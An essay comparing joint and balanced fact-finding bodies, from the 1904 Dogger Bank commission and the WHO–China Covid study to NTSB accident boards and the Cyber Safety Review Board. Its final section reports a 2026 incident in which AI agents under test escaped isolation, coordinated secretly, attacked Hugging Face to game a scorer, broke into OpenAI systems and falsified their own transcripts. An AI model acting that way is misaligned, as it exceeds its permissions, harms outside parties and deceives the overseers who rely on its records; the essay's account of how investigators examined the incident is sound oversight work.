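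Britain and Russia therefore chose which governments would supply neutral members, but not the individuals. The commission decided by majority, so if the British and Russian admirals disagreed, either needed the votes of two of the three neutral members. The neutral members were not entirely detached, since France was Russia's ally and had recently settled its colonial disputes with Britain. But these ties also gave France a reason to want a result both countries could accept.

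The Evening Post (1904) reported that a clause on blaming the officers concerned disappeared from the draft mandate, which caused a crisis between the two governments lasting several days. Russia's ambassador in London warned his government that Britain would act on its own if Russia broke its promise. The final text let the commission assign blame to people of any nationality, which allowed it to find the Russians guilty without presuming that they were.

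Each government promised evidence only "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", so neither had to hand over everything. But neither controlled all the evidence, because the witnesses included both British fishermen and Russian sailors. *The North Sea Commission* reports that the British commissioner, Sir Lewis Beaumont, also got reporters into the sessions where witnesses testified.

Choate (1905), *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, contains the copy of the commission's report that the US ambassador in London sent to Washington. The majority found that no torpedo boats had been nearby, that opening fire was not justifiable and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. They thought the firing to starboard had gone on too long, and regretted that he had not told the authorities that the trawlers needed help when he passed through the Strait of Dover. Evidence from the Russian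 side showed that another of the fleet's admirals had passed the same trawlers earlier that night, lit them up with his searchlight, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

The Russian commissioner, Admiral Fyodor Dubasov, maintained that suspicious vessels had approached with hostile intent, and the report recorded his disagreement. But he agreed with the others that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. All five also agreed that Rozhestvensky had done everything he could to protect boats he recognised as trawlers, and they declared that their findings did not discredit his military qualities or humanity.

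### How the wording became softer

A newspaper dispatch, *The North Sea Outrage*, describes the private deliberations, relying on the French paper *Echo de Paris*. Beaumont wanted to write that Rozhestvensky had "no right to fire", and the American admiral supported him. Dubasov threatened not to sign. The French admiral, Ernest Fournier, mediated, and Beaumont and the American gave way. Dubasov also claimed to have proof of the suspicious vessels but did not wish to produce it.

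This account is second-hand, and the dispatch is openly hostile to Russia, but it fits the published text and the commission's rules. Under the declaration, three members could decide any question, but all five had to sign the report. Dubasov could not stop the majority from finding against Russia, but he could bargain over the wording by threatening to withhold his signature.

British readers reasonably asked how an admiral could fire on fishing boats without justification, leave them without help and still deserve praise for his humanity. Despite the praise, the report kept its findings of fact, so readers could judge the admiral for themselves. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *The Dogger Bank Enquiry* (1905) reported that American newspapers mocked the attempt to whitewash Russia, while the American commissioner thought the report practically upheld the whole British case.

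In March 1905 Russia paid £65,000 in compensation. According to *The Russian Outrage*, the fishermen had claimed more than £103,000, but the British government reduced the claims. The commission's report was not the only reason for the payment. *North Sea Commission* reports that Russia's representatives had offered compensation before the commission finished, while still denying that the admiral was responsible. Russia was already willing to pay for a mistake, and the commission established that there had been one, in terms that let both governments drop the matter.

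### The Hague procedure

The Dogger Bank commission followed a model that states had adopted at The Hague five years earlier. Under the 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, states that disagreed about facts could create a commission of inquiry by special agreement. The convention recommended this only for disputes involving "neither honour nor vital interests". It limited the commission's report to a statement of facts and left the states free to decide how to act on the findings.

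These limits made an inquiry easier to accept, because a government could agree to one without promising to pay, apologise or punish anyone. Britain and Russia went further and asked the commission who was to blame, in a dispute that touched the honour of the Russian navy. A report confined to facts might have damaged Rozhestvensky almost as much, because once the commission had found that there were no torpedo boats, he could argue little except that his mistake was reasonable.

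The *1907 Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes* still limited inquiries to facts, but added a detailed procedure that applied unless the parties chose different rules. Each state would name two commissioners, only one of whom could be its own national, and the four would choose a fifth. If they could not agree, other states would try to choose, and as a last resort the parties would draw lots, so a state could delay the choice but not block it forever.

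The 1907 rules also dealt with the threat Dubasov had reportedly used. If a member refused to sign, the report would note the refusal but remain valid. A commissioner could still try to persuade his colleagues to soften the report's wording.

The convention gave the parties little control over the findings, but their control over the evidence changed less and was still extensive. States promised to supply information "as fully as they may think possible" and to use their own laws to bring witnesses before the commission. But the commission had to summon those witnesses through their government, and it needed a state's permission to visit its territory. Its sittings were closed, except the one at which the report would be read out, and publishing the minutes or documents required the parties' consent.

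States have rarely used the procedure. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* counts five such commissions since 1899, the latest in 1961–62. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* (2016) proposes the Dogger Bank model for the shooting down of flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, arguing that this would meet Russia's objections to the tribunal it had vetoed. Russia might have agreed to such a commission. But in 1905 Russia admitted firing and was ready to pay, whereas it has denied any part in destroying the airliner, so a commission would have found it much harder to get evidence.

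### Indonesia and Timor-Leste

East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted overwhelmingly for independence in August 1999. Indonesian forces and the militias they supported killed more than a thousand people around the time of the vote and destroyed much of the territory. In 2005 Indonesia and the new state of Timor-Leste created a Commission of Truth and Friendship to establish the "conclusive truth" about these events. Each country named five members, and the commission had no neutral member.

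The terms of reference alarmed human rights groups. The terms barred the commission from recommending prosecutions or reparations but let it recommend amnesty, according to ICTJ's *Timor-Leste* (2005). TAPOL (2005), a British group that campaigns on human rights in Indonesia, pointed out that the terms provided for rehabilitating people wrongly accused but never mentioned victims. The Judicial System Monitoring Program's *'Commission of Truth and Friendship' seeks to end the search for justice* (2005) concluded that the main purpose was to protect senior Indonesian officials from prosecution.

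The United Nations refused to take part because the commission could recommend amnesty for crimes against humanity. Its refusal deprived the commission of testimony from UN staff, who had organised the vote and witnessed some of the violence. But their testimony would have lent the UN's authority to a process that might excuse the people they accused.

In July 2008 the commission delivered its report, *Per Memoriam ad Spem* ("Through Memory to Hope"). It concluded that crimes against humanity had taken place, and that Indonesia's army, police and civilian government bore institutional responsibility along with the militias, according to a statement by human rights groups in Scoop's *East Timor*. It also held pro-independence groups responsible for some illegal detentions, and it recommended no amnesties. ICTJ's *An Unfinished Truth* (2009) describes how the report surprised many observers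 who had expected a whitewash.

### Why it went further than critics expected

The commission did not depend on the Indonesian army for its evidence. Its mandate required it to review the work of earlier bodies, including a UN-backed prosecution unit, Timor-Leste's own truth commission and an inquiry by Indonesia's national human rights commission, which had already implicated the army. To clear the army, the commission would have had to explain away findings from both countries. The record was too large for the commission to review every file, according to research notes by McMaster University (2021), but the main conclusions were hard to avoid.

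Accepting responsibility also had few consequences. The commission dealt with institutions rather than individuals, and its findings could not put a general on trial. These terms, which critics disliked, probably made it easier for Indonesian members to agree to a finding against their own country. They might have resisted much harder if the finding had led to arrests.

The critics may have helped. After the UN's refusal and years of accusations of a whitewash, a report that cleared Indonesia would have had almost no credibility abroad. This gave the commissioners a reason to follow the evidence, though it is hard to tell how much it influenced them.

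Equal membership then made the result more convincing. A majority of the ten members was six, so any majority finding against Indonesia needed the vote of at least one Indonesian member. That vote made the endorsement much stronger than five Timorese votes alone would have been.

However, the two governments were not really opponents, because both wanted to put 1999 behind them and Timor-Leste, which was small and poor, needed good relations with its neighbour. No delegation represented people who wanted trials. The presidents accepted the report together in Bali, but The Japan Times (2008) argued that the exercise had put friendship ahead of accountability, an approach with little support among the Timorese. Santoso (2008), in *CTF report*, called the document a political compromise rather than a complete factual account.

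The commission also treated events before 1999 as outside its mandate, covering them only in a background chapter, so it made no findings on most of the 24-year occupation. Its report had little effect. In *Inconvenient Truths*, Hernawan and Walsh (2015) found that the Indonesian government had followed up some of the recommendations, but they thought neither country felt much ownership of the report, although the two had produced it jointly.

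### The WHO and China study

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked its director-general to help find the source of the virus that causes COVID-19. WHO could not investigate in China without the government's consent. WHO and China agreed that Chinese scientists would do the first studies and that an international team would then review the results with them.

The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 from other countries and international organisations. Unlike the Dogger Bank commission, it had no members who could break a tie between the two halves. One of the international members, Peter Daszak, also had a conflict of interest. The team had to assess the possibility of a laboratory accident, and he led EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation that had funded research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. De Greiff's proposed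 rule for truth commissions, if applied here, would probably have excluded him.

The international members of the joint WHO-China study of Covid-19's origins were in China from 14 January to 10 February 2021 and spent the first two weeks in quarantine. Chinese hospitals, laboratories and health agencies held almost all the evidence. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member, said the team had asked for raw data on 174 patients from December 2019 but received only a summary. The team needed the raw data to check others' decisions about who counted as a case and when each person had fallen ill.

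The joint report, published in March 2021, ranked four explanations:

| Explanation | Joint team's assessment |
|---|---|
| Spread from the original animal host through another animal | Likely to very likely |
| Direct spread from the original animal host to people | Possible to likely |
| Spread through frozen food | Possible |
| Laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely |

Tedros welcomed the report but said that the team had not assessed the laboratory explanation extensively enough and that all explanations remained open. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, complained that the study had started late and lacked complete, original data and samples.

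The team had scientific reasons for its ranking. Earlier coronaviruses had reached people through animals, many of the first known patients had links to the Huanan market in Wuhan, and the team had seen no evidence that any laboratory held a close relative of the virus before the outbreak. But the last point depended heavily on what the laboratories told the team, which spent only a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology and did not audit its records. The evidence could reasonably support ranking an animal source above a laboratory accident, but not calling an accident "extremely unlikely".

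Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international half, gave another reason to doubt that phrase. He told Danish television in August 2021 that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory in the report. They eventually agreed to include it on condition that the report recommended no specific studies to pursue it. The Chinese members seem to have bargained over wording, as Dubasov had, but he was bargaining over how harshly to describe an event his colleagues thought they understood. In Wuhan the wording expressed a probability, so readers could not tell how much of it came from the evidence and how much from the negotiation.

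### What the missing data could have changed

Later evidence shows that the joint report had gaps on the animal trade as well as on laboratories. The report had found no verified accounts of live mammals on sale at the Huanan market around 2019. In June 2021 a team led by Xiao Xiao published a survey that had recorded more than 47,000 wild animals on sale in Wuhan's markets between May 2017 and November 2019, including raccoon dogs and civets, which can carry related viruses.

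In 2023 foreign scientists noticed that Chinese researchers had briefly posted genetic data from swabs taken at the market in early 2020. Some of the swabs that had tested positive for the virus also contained raccoon dog DNA. This finding would have been useful to the joint team two years earlier, although it did not prove that the animals were infected. Tedros said that China could and should have shared the data three years before. The data supported an animal source, so the evidence China withheld was not limited to evidence that pointed to a laboratory.

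In July 2021, WHO proposed a second phase, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan, but China rejected it. WHO then set up a permanent scientific advisory group, inviting applications and publishing the proposed names for comment. This meant that China no longer named half the members, although it still held the data.

The advisory group reported in June 2025. It thought the weight of the available evidence favoured spread from animals, directly or through another species, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at its laboratories. WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the virus's origins but had not received them. One of the group's 27 members resigned shortly before publication,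 and three more asked for their names to be removed.

The change in membership made the group more candid about what it didn't know, which was an improvement over the 2021 ranking. But even better members could not answer the question without records in Wuhan. China's refusal to share them does not prove that a laboratory was to blame, since China might have refused even if none was.

### What balanced membership can settle

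| | Dogger Bank | Truth and Friendship | WHO and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One from each state, three from other navies | Five from each state | 17 from China, 17 from elsewhere |
| Evidence | Each side had its own witnesses | Earlier inquiries had collected most of it | China held almost all of it |
| Decisions | Majority vote, with outsiders holding the balance | Equal delegations, with nobody to break a tie | Joint assessment by both halves |
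| Outcome | Finding against Russia, with a recorded dissent, and compensation | Institutional responsibility, but no prosecutions | A disputed ranking, then a finding that the data were insufficient |

The Dogger Bank commission had the best voting rule, but the Commission of Truth and Friendship also made a finding against one of its founders, even though it had no neutral members. Both had evidence that the accused state could not withhold. The joint study in Wuhan did not, and giving neutral members the deciding votes would not have provided it. This conclusion is tentative because there are only three cases, and because the origin of a virus is harder to establish than who fired on a trawler.

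Balanced membership works best when two governments disagree about what happened, each has some of the evidence, and both would rather end the dispute than win it. The commission can then produce an account that neither government can easily dismiss as the other's propaganda. Balanced membership does much less to protect people whose interests differ from both governments', such as a Timorese family that wanted a trial. A joint commission could give such people seats, or at least let them question witnesses and publish a reply.

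Having equal numbers of members from each state also encourages compromise, which helps when deciding how to apologise but harms estimates of probability. If members disagree about how likely an explanation is, the commission's report should include each side's estimate and reasons, just as the Dogger Bank report recorded Dubasov's dissent. It should also list the evidence the commission requested but did not receive. The founding agreement could specify the most important records and require the states to deliver them before the members start drafting, since a state that already has the report it wanted has little reason to hand over more evidence.

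## Accident boards that admit manufacturers and regulators as parties

WHO's advisers could not settle the origin of Covid-19 because China held the records. Air crash investigators have a similar problem, since the manufacturer knows the aircraft much better than they do. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, has a party system that lets companies and agencies involved in an accident help gather the facts. The board then decides the cause without them.

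Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. In 1974 Congress separated the board from the department so that it could criticise the regulator freely. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three may belong to one political party, and at least three must have relevant expertise (Elias, 2006, *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a report for Congress). The board can recommend safety changes but cannot order them.

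### From the crash site to the finding of cause

The NTSB investigator in charge chooses the parties. The NTSB's rules (2021) limit party status to organisations whose staff, work or products were involved in the accident and that can supply technical experts. An airline, an aircraft manufacturer and a pilots' union might all qualify. In an aviation case, only the FAA has a right to take part. Where possible, a party must send people who were not directly involved in the accident. Lawyers, insurers and anyone representing claimants cannot take part, which also keeps out experts working for victims' families.

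Company representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, in which they promise to follow the NTSB's directions, withhold nothing relevant and not use the investigation to prepare for a lawsuit. Their employer may still use the facts in court later. A party that reviews its own procedures because of the accident must tell the investigator in charge and hand over its findings. Parties may not comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts its final report.

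The investigator in charge divides the work among groups, each under an NTSB group chairman. Members must tell the chairman what they find before they tell their own party's coordinator. Before leaving the site, they all sign the group's notes, adding any objections they could not resolve. The chairman then drafts a factual report and asks the group for comments, but doesn't need its agreement.

The NTSB's staff analyse the facts without the parties. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties may submit their own proposed cause and recommendations, which go into a public file. The board then debates the final report at a public meeting, where the parties can't speak to its members. Parties that disagree with the result can petition the board to reconsider.

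Parties are kept out of the analysis to keep it neutral, according to slides on the National Academies website. Others in the group can check a manufacturer's measurement of a crack, but they can't check in the same way whether the crack mattered more than the pilot's reaction to it. Keeping parties out of the analysis doesn't fully protect it, because someone who influences which parts the group tests can also influence the conclusion. The NTSB alone therefore decides when and how to test evidence.

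### Why the NTSB lets the manufacturer in

A manufacturer has the design records, the test data and the engineers who can explain them. The NTSB has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents and about 500 other transport accidents a year. Even if it hired more specialists, it would struggle to keep an expert on every aircraft and engine.

Taking part also helps a company fix a dangerous fault before the final report. Under the old rules, parties thought they needed permission to share information with colleagues, according to ISHN's *NTSB proposes changes in investigation procedures*. The NTSB's *Investigation Procedures* (2017), the first revision in twenty years, lets parties share information with people who need it to deal with a safety problem. The company must tell the NTSB about any resulting safety improvement before making it.

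The parties can also check one another. Salon (1999) reported the defenders' argument that findings are balanced because every party has a conflict of interest. If an airline blames the aircraft, the manufacturer's engineers can object. But this check works only when the parties' interests differ. An airline and a manufacturer might both prefer to blame a dead pilot, and passengers have no representative in the group.

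The NTSB relies partly on goodwill, but it can also enter an accident site, copy records, take wreckage and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The largest fine it could impose by itself under the 2021 rules was $1,742, so a large manufacturer has more reason to fear losing its place in the investigation.

### RAND's criticism and the NTSB's response

A series of difficult crashes in the 1990s strained the party system. In *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*, the head of the NTSB named several, including USAir flight 427 and TWA flight 800, as reasons for asking the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to review the system.

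Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000), in *Safety in the Skies*, concluded that the NTSB's party system usually worked well, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation's integrity or appear to. They thought the danger had grown because a major crash could now expose a company to far larger damages and far more harm to its reputation, and because the NTSB's findings had become more important in lawsuits.

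US law bars the use of the board's finding of cause as evidence in a suit for damages. But the Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation* explains that the ban does not cover investigators' factual reports. The parties help to prepare those reports, so they still have a legal interest in the investigation even when they are kept out of the analysis.

RAND wanted independent consultants and academics to become full participants instead of occasional advisers. It suggested that the NTSB survey the country's laboratories and universities and make formal agreements with the useful ones. In *The Book Shelf*, a review for an air disaster group, Kahl (2001) highlighted another proposal, which would let claimants ask the board to reconsider when a lawsuit turned up new evidence. She also warned that investigators who depend on a company must know enough to ask it the right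 questions.

Elias found that by 2006 the NTSB had made an agreement with NASA and worked closely with defence laboratories, but that outside experts still mostly played a supporting role. The 2021 rules define a party as an organisation involved in the accident, so an unconnected university laboratory cannot be one. The guidance for parties also bars consultants from the investigative groups except in "extremely rare circumstances". The NTSB has thus kept the arrangement RAND criticised, with conditions such as the duty to disclose internal reviews. For a major crash, adding independent engineers would probably be worth the cost, because they could question the manufacturer's explanations without putting their own employer at risk.

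Parties can also try to influence the analysis from outside, as happened in the inquiry into American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in New York in November 2001. Ellen Engleman Conners, a former NTSB chairman, said the airline and the manufacturer, Airbus, had both put intense pressure on board members. She thought the lobbying had delayed the investigation without changing its outcome. But in a split vote, the board reordered the causes its staff had proposed, putting more emphasis on the aircraft's rudder controls and less on the airline's pilot training.

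This change favored American Airlines over Airbus, but there was a defensible reason for it. The new order matched the report's new recommendations, which concerned the rudder, whereas the board had already made recommendations about training. Two members objected that the board should base the cause on the evidence instead of the recommendations. Their public dissent showed readers what had changed, but not whether lobbying had played a part.

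### The sanction on Boeing

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Two days later Boeing signed the party agreement, which included a promise to withhold nothing. In March the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied the names of workers on the team that handled such doors. Boeing provided names soon afterwards, partly because of the public embarrassment.

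On 25 June Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice-president for quality, discussed the accident at a media briefing without the NTSB's permission. Two days later the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive to complain that she had released unpublished information and speculated about possible causes. The agency had verified that some of her statements were inaccurate or unknown to its investigators. It also objected that Boeing's chief engineer had ruled out a design or manufacturing fault in a separate incident that the agency was still investigating.

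The NTSB considered removing Boeing but kept it as a party, with all of a party's duties. Boeing lost access to the information investigators were producing. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the company would have to answer a subpoena for an August hearing but could not question other participants. According to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024), the NTSB also said it would give the Justice Department details of Boeing's release of non-public information, and the department was already investigating whether the company had broken a 2021 settlement over two fatal crashes.

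Boeing said it deeply regretted the comments and had meant to make clear its responsibility for the accident, according to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*. Boeing may have meant that, but the rule is useful even when a company admits fault, because a party that describes an accident first can influence witnesses and the public before anyone has checked its account. The NTSB also complained that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the individual responsible for the work, when investigators were looking for the cause.

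The sanction was well chosen because it took away a benefit without releasing Boeing from its obligations. This would have been harder in an inquiry without subpoena powers, since a company that lost its access could have stopped cooperating. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and also criticised the FAA's oversight. Boeing's party status did not protect it from a damaging finding, though the missing bolts made the case unusually clear.

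### When the regulator is under investigation

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA ran the air traffic control system and had approved the helicopter routes, so the NTSB had to investigate an agency that was by law automatically a party to the inquiry.

A year later the NTSB found that systemic failures by the FAA had led to the collision. According to Shepardson's *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, the board concluded that the FAA had allowed helicopters close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from aeroplanes, and had failed to review data or act on recommendations to move the helicopters away. The NTSB would have found it much harder to publish this finding if it had still been part of the transport department.

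Separation from the department did not secure access to witnesses. Homendy told the Senate in February 2026 that "numerous people were afraid to talk to us" and did not want formal interviews, according to AVweb's *Senate Panel Advances FAA Safety Review*. This is the investigator's account, and the FAA employees' fear doesn't prove that managers had threatened them. But it suggests an agency can cooperate officially while its employees hold back what they know.

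NTSB witnesses may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer, but investigators can remove a representative who speaks up for the employer's interests, which is not allowed. This rule helps during the interview but doesn't protect the witness's career afterwards. The NTSB can compel a frightened employee to attend, but it may get only narrow answers. Because the FAA has a legal right to take part, the NTSB could not simply threaten it with expulsion, as it had threatened Boeing.

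The NTSB is also less independent of the president than of the FAA. In May 2025, during the investigation, President Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown. The board's separation from the transport department did not protect him, though the board still made its finding against a federal agency.

Congress has struggled to act on the NTSB's recommendations. Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* reports Homendy's testimony that the Senate's ROTOR Act would have prevented the collision. The bill would require more aircraft to use equipment that broadcasts and receives their positions. The Senate passed it unanimously in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House. The House passed its own bill by 396 votes to 10 in April 2026, and in July the two chambers were still trying to reconcile the two bills.

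A separate Senate bill would require the FAA to convene an expert panel on its own safety management. The FAA would again take part in an inquiry into itself, and the NTSB would have only a nonvoting seat. But the panel would send its report, with any dissents, to Congress as well as the FAA, and the FAA would have to publish it within five days.

### Annex 13 and flight 752

When an accident involves more than one country, investigators follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. It makes the state where the accident happened responsible for investigating, as the NTSB explains in its rules. This makes sense for most crashes because that state has legal authority over the site and can usually reach it first.

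Other states with a close connection to the aircraft, including those where it was registered, designed and manufactured and the airline's home state, can appoint an accredited representative. The representatives can examine wreckage, see relevant evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. They can also bring technical advisers, which is how a manufacturer usually takes part in a foreign investigation. The NTSB provides the accredited representative for the United States when an American-built aircraft crashes in another country. A state whose only connection is that its citizens died may send an expert, who has narrower rights.

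Annex 13 requires the investigating authority to be independent and the investigating state to send a draft report to the states taking part. The investigating state must then either include the substance of their comments or, if those states wish, attach the comments to the report. But a state remains responsible for investigating even when its own forces may have destroyed the aircraft.

On 8 January 2020 Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops. Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot it down, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then admitted shooting down the plane and blamed human error. Under Annex 13 Iran led the investigation, through a body inside its civil aviation authority. Iran therefore had to explain the conduct of its own armed forces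 and why civilian flights were still leaving Tehran.

Ukraine and the United States could appoint accredited representatives, but neither could lead the investigation. Canada lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, yet the annex entitled it only to appoint an expert. Iran held the flight recorders for six months before French investigators downloaded their data in Paris in July 2020. The recorders could show what happened on the aircraft, but the Iranian military held the evidence about the decision to fire.

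Iran said in its final report, in March 2021, that an air defence unit had failed to realign its equipment after moving, mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without authorisation. Canada's transport safety board complained that the report gave little evidence for this account and did not properly explain why the errors occurred. A separate Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned to shoot down the aircraft, but blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iranian authorities. Iran's basic explanation may therefore be true, but outsiders could not check it against the military records.

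Annex 13 lets a state delegate an investigation to another country. After the destruction of flight MH17, Ukraine delegated the investigation to the Netherlands, which had lost the most citizens. The Dutch Safety Board later criticised Ukraine for leaving its airspace open. Requiring a state to delegate whenever its own forces are suspected would fix the most obvious conflict of interest in the annex, but it would not make that state's military hand over its records.

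### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board to review major cyber incidents. Its supporters compared it with the NTSB, but its full members included industry executives as well as government officials, so the executives had a say in its conclusions.

This gave the board expertise that it could not easily have hired, but its members might work for a company under review or one of its competitors. The board handled these conflicts mainly through recusal. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the board's deputy chair, stayed out of its review of Microsoft, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, acted as deputy chair in her place. A Google executive could have gained from a report that damaged Microsoft, so bias against the investigated party was as much a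 concern as bias in its favour.

The board could not compel evidence and did not control its own agenda. Biden ordered it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian spies had entered US government networks, but its first report, in 2022, dealt with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used software library. There was a case for studying the newer problem, but the board never produced a SolarWinds review.

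The US Cyber Safety Review Board's third report, in April 2024, was much tougher than one might expect from a voluntary process. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge credentials and read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul".

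Microsoft cooperated with the review, and the board's questions led it to correct its public account. The company had published a theory of how the hackers obtained the key, but later found no evidence for an important part of it. It issued the correction in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it would. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue in the report when he testified to Congress that June.

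Microsoft had unusually strong reasons to cooperate, because the US government was both a major customer and a victim, and Congress was watching. A company with fewer government contracts might have refused, and the board could have done little except report the refusal. The Department of Homeland Security had asked Congress in 2023 to give the board subpoena powers, but Congress did not grant them.

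On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the cyber board. This stopped the board's unfinished review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. The board had existed under an executive order, so the new administration could dismiss its members without asking Congress. A 2026 bill proposes a review board for cyber and AI incidents.

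## The outside investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face attack

The Cyber Safety Review Board would have been an obvious choice to investigate what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, but it no longer existed. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own. The company had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software.

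OpenAI first said its models were trying to cheat on the test and had worked out that Hugging Face held the answers, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

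Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents already knew how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check.

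### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, to 13 July, when it said the last serious attack on Hugging Face took place. These limits are sensible for a study of one attack. But OpenAI had also told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The inquiry's terms excluded both. The team also could not check OpenAI's reason for the start date, because nearly everything it read dated from 7 July or later.

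Within that period, the team could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and whether the test had encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI requested the last question. It was a fair question, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the test's target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks were the most likely to look for ways to cheat. It also suited OpenAI, because the answer put part of the blame on a flawed test.

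None of the seven questions covered what people at OpenAI had done. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents breaking out of their test environments as early as May. The inquiry could not examine who knew about this, what they did about it or why the agents could carry on for days in July. The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. Canada's government stopped the Somalia Inquiry before it had finished questioning the army's leaders, but OpenAI's managers were outside this inquiry's scope from the start. This limited scope may help explain why the company was fairly generous with evidence about its software.

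The terms also fell short of what METR had called for a day earlier, which included running the models involved and examining their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### How the evidence grew

The team spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could not search the company's systems itself, so it asked for records and OpenAI's staff assembled them.

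The two main kinds of record were a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The team started with about 80 transcripts and later received more at its request.

| Visit | Transcripts by the end | What the team concluded about its evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 285 | Too little time and too many doubts about the data for confident conclusions |
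| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts covered a minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The agents in the set wrote well over 95 per cent of the board's messages |

OpenAI's staff had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. This can miss agents that planned or helped without leaving the expected traces, though it is a natural way to start investigating an attack. On 3 August the team proposed a much fuller set, but said it was willing to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that reconstructing the fuller set would take much longer.

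The team then tested how much of the activity its transcripts were missing. It took a random sample of messages, found 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of them to an agent in the transcripts. It reported this in the draft it sent OpenAI on 7 August. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. OpenAI then collected a more complete set of transcripts and invited the team back.

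The team's main leverage was publicity, and it seems to have worked. OpenAI faced the prospect of an outside report saying that most of the relevant activity was missing. It could have accepted such a report, so it deserves some credit for supplying what was missing.

The team discovered only on its third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained false entries. The ones the team found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But the team could not rule out having missed subtler falsification. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public would probably not have learned about the falsification from the outside report.

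To check the final set, the team had AI agents trace another 100 random messages. The agents found the exact action behind 93, linked six more to an agent in the set, and could not place the remaining one. If the set had covered only 95 per cent of messages, there would have been about a 4 per cent chance that a random sample of 100 left at most one unplaced. So the set was probably close to complete, at least for the main message board.

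However, OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board. It made the copy on 20 July, when agents had enough access to its systems that they might have been able to alter messages. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had done so, and they found no sign that OpenAI had tampered with the records. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the team saw nothing to suggest otherwise.

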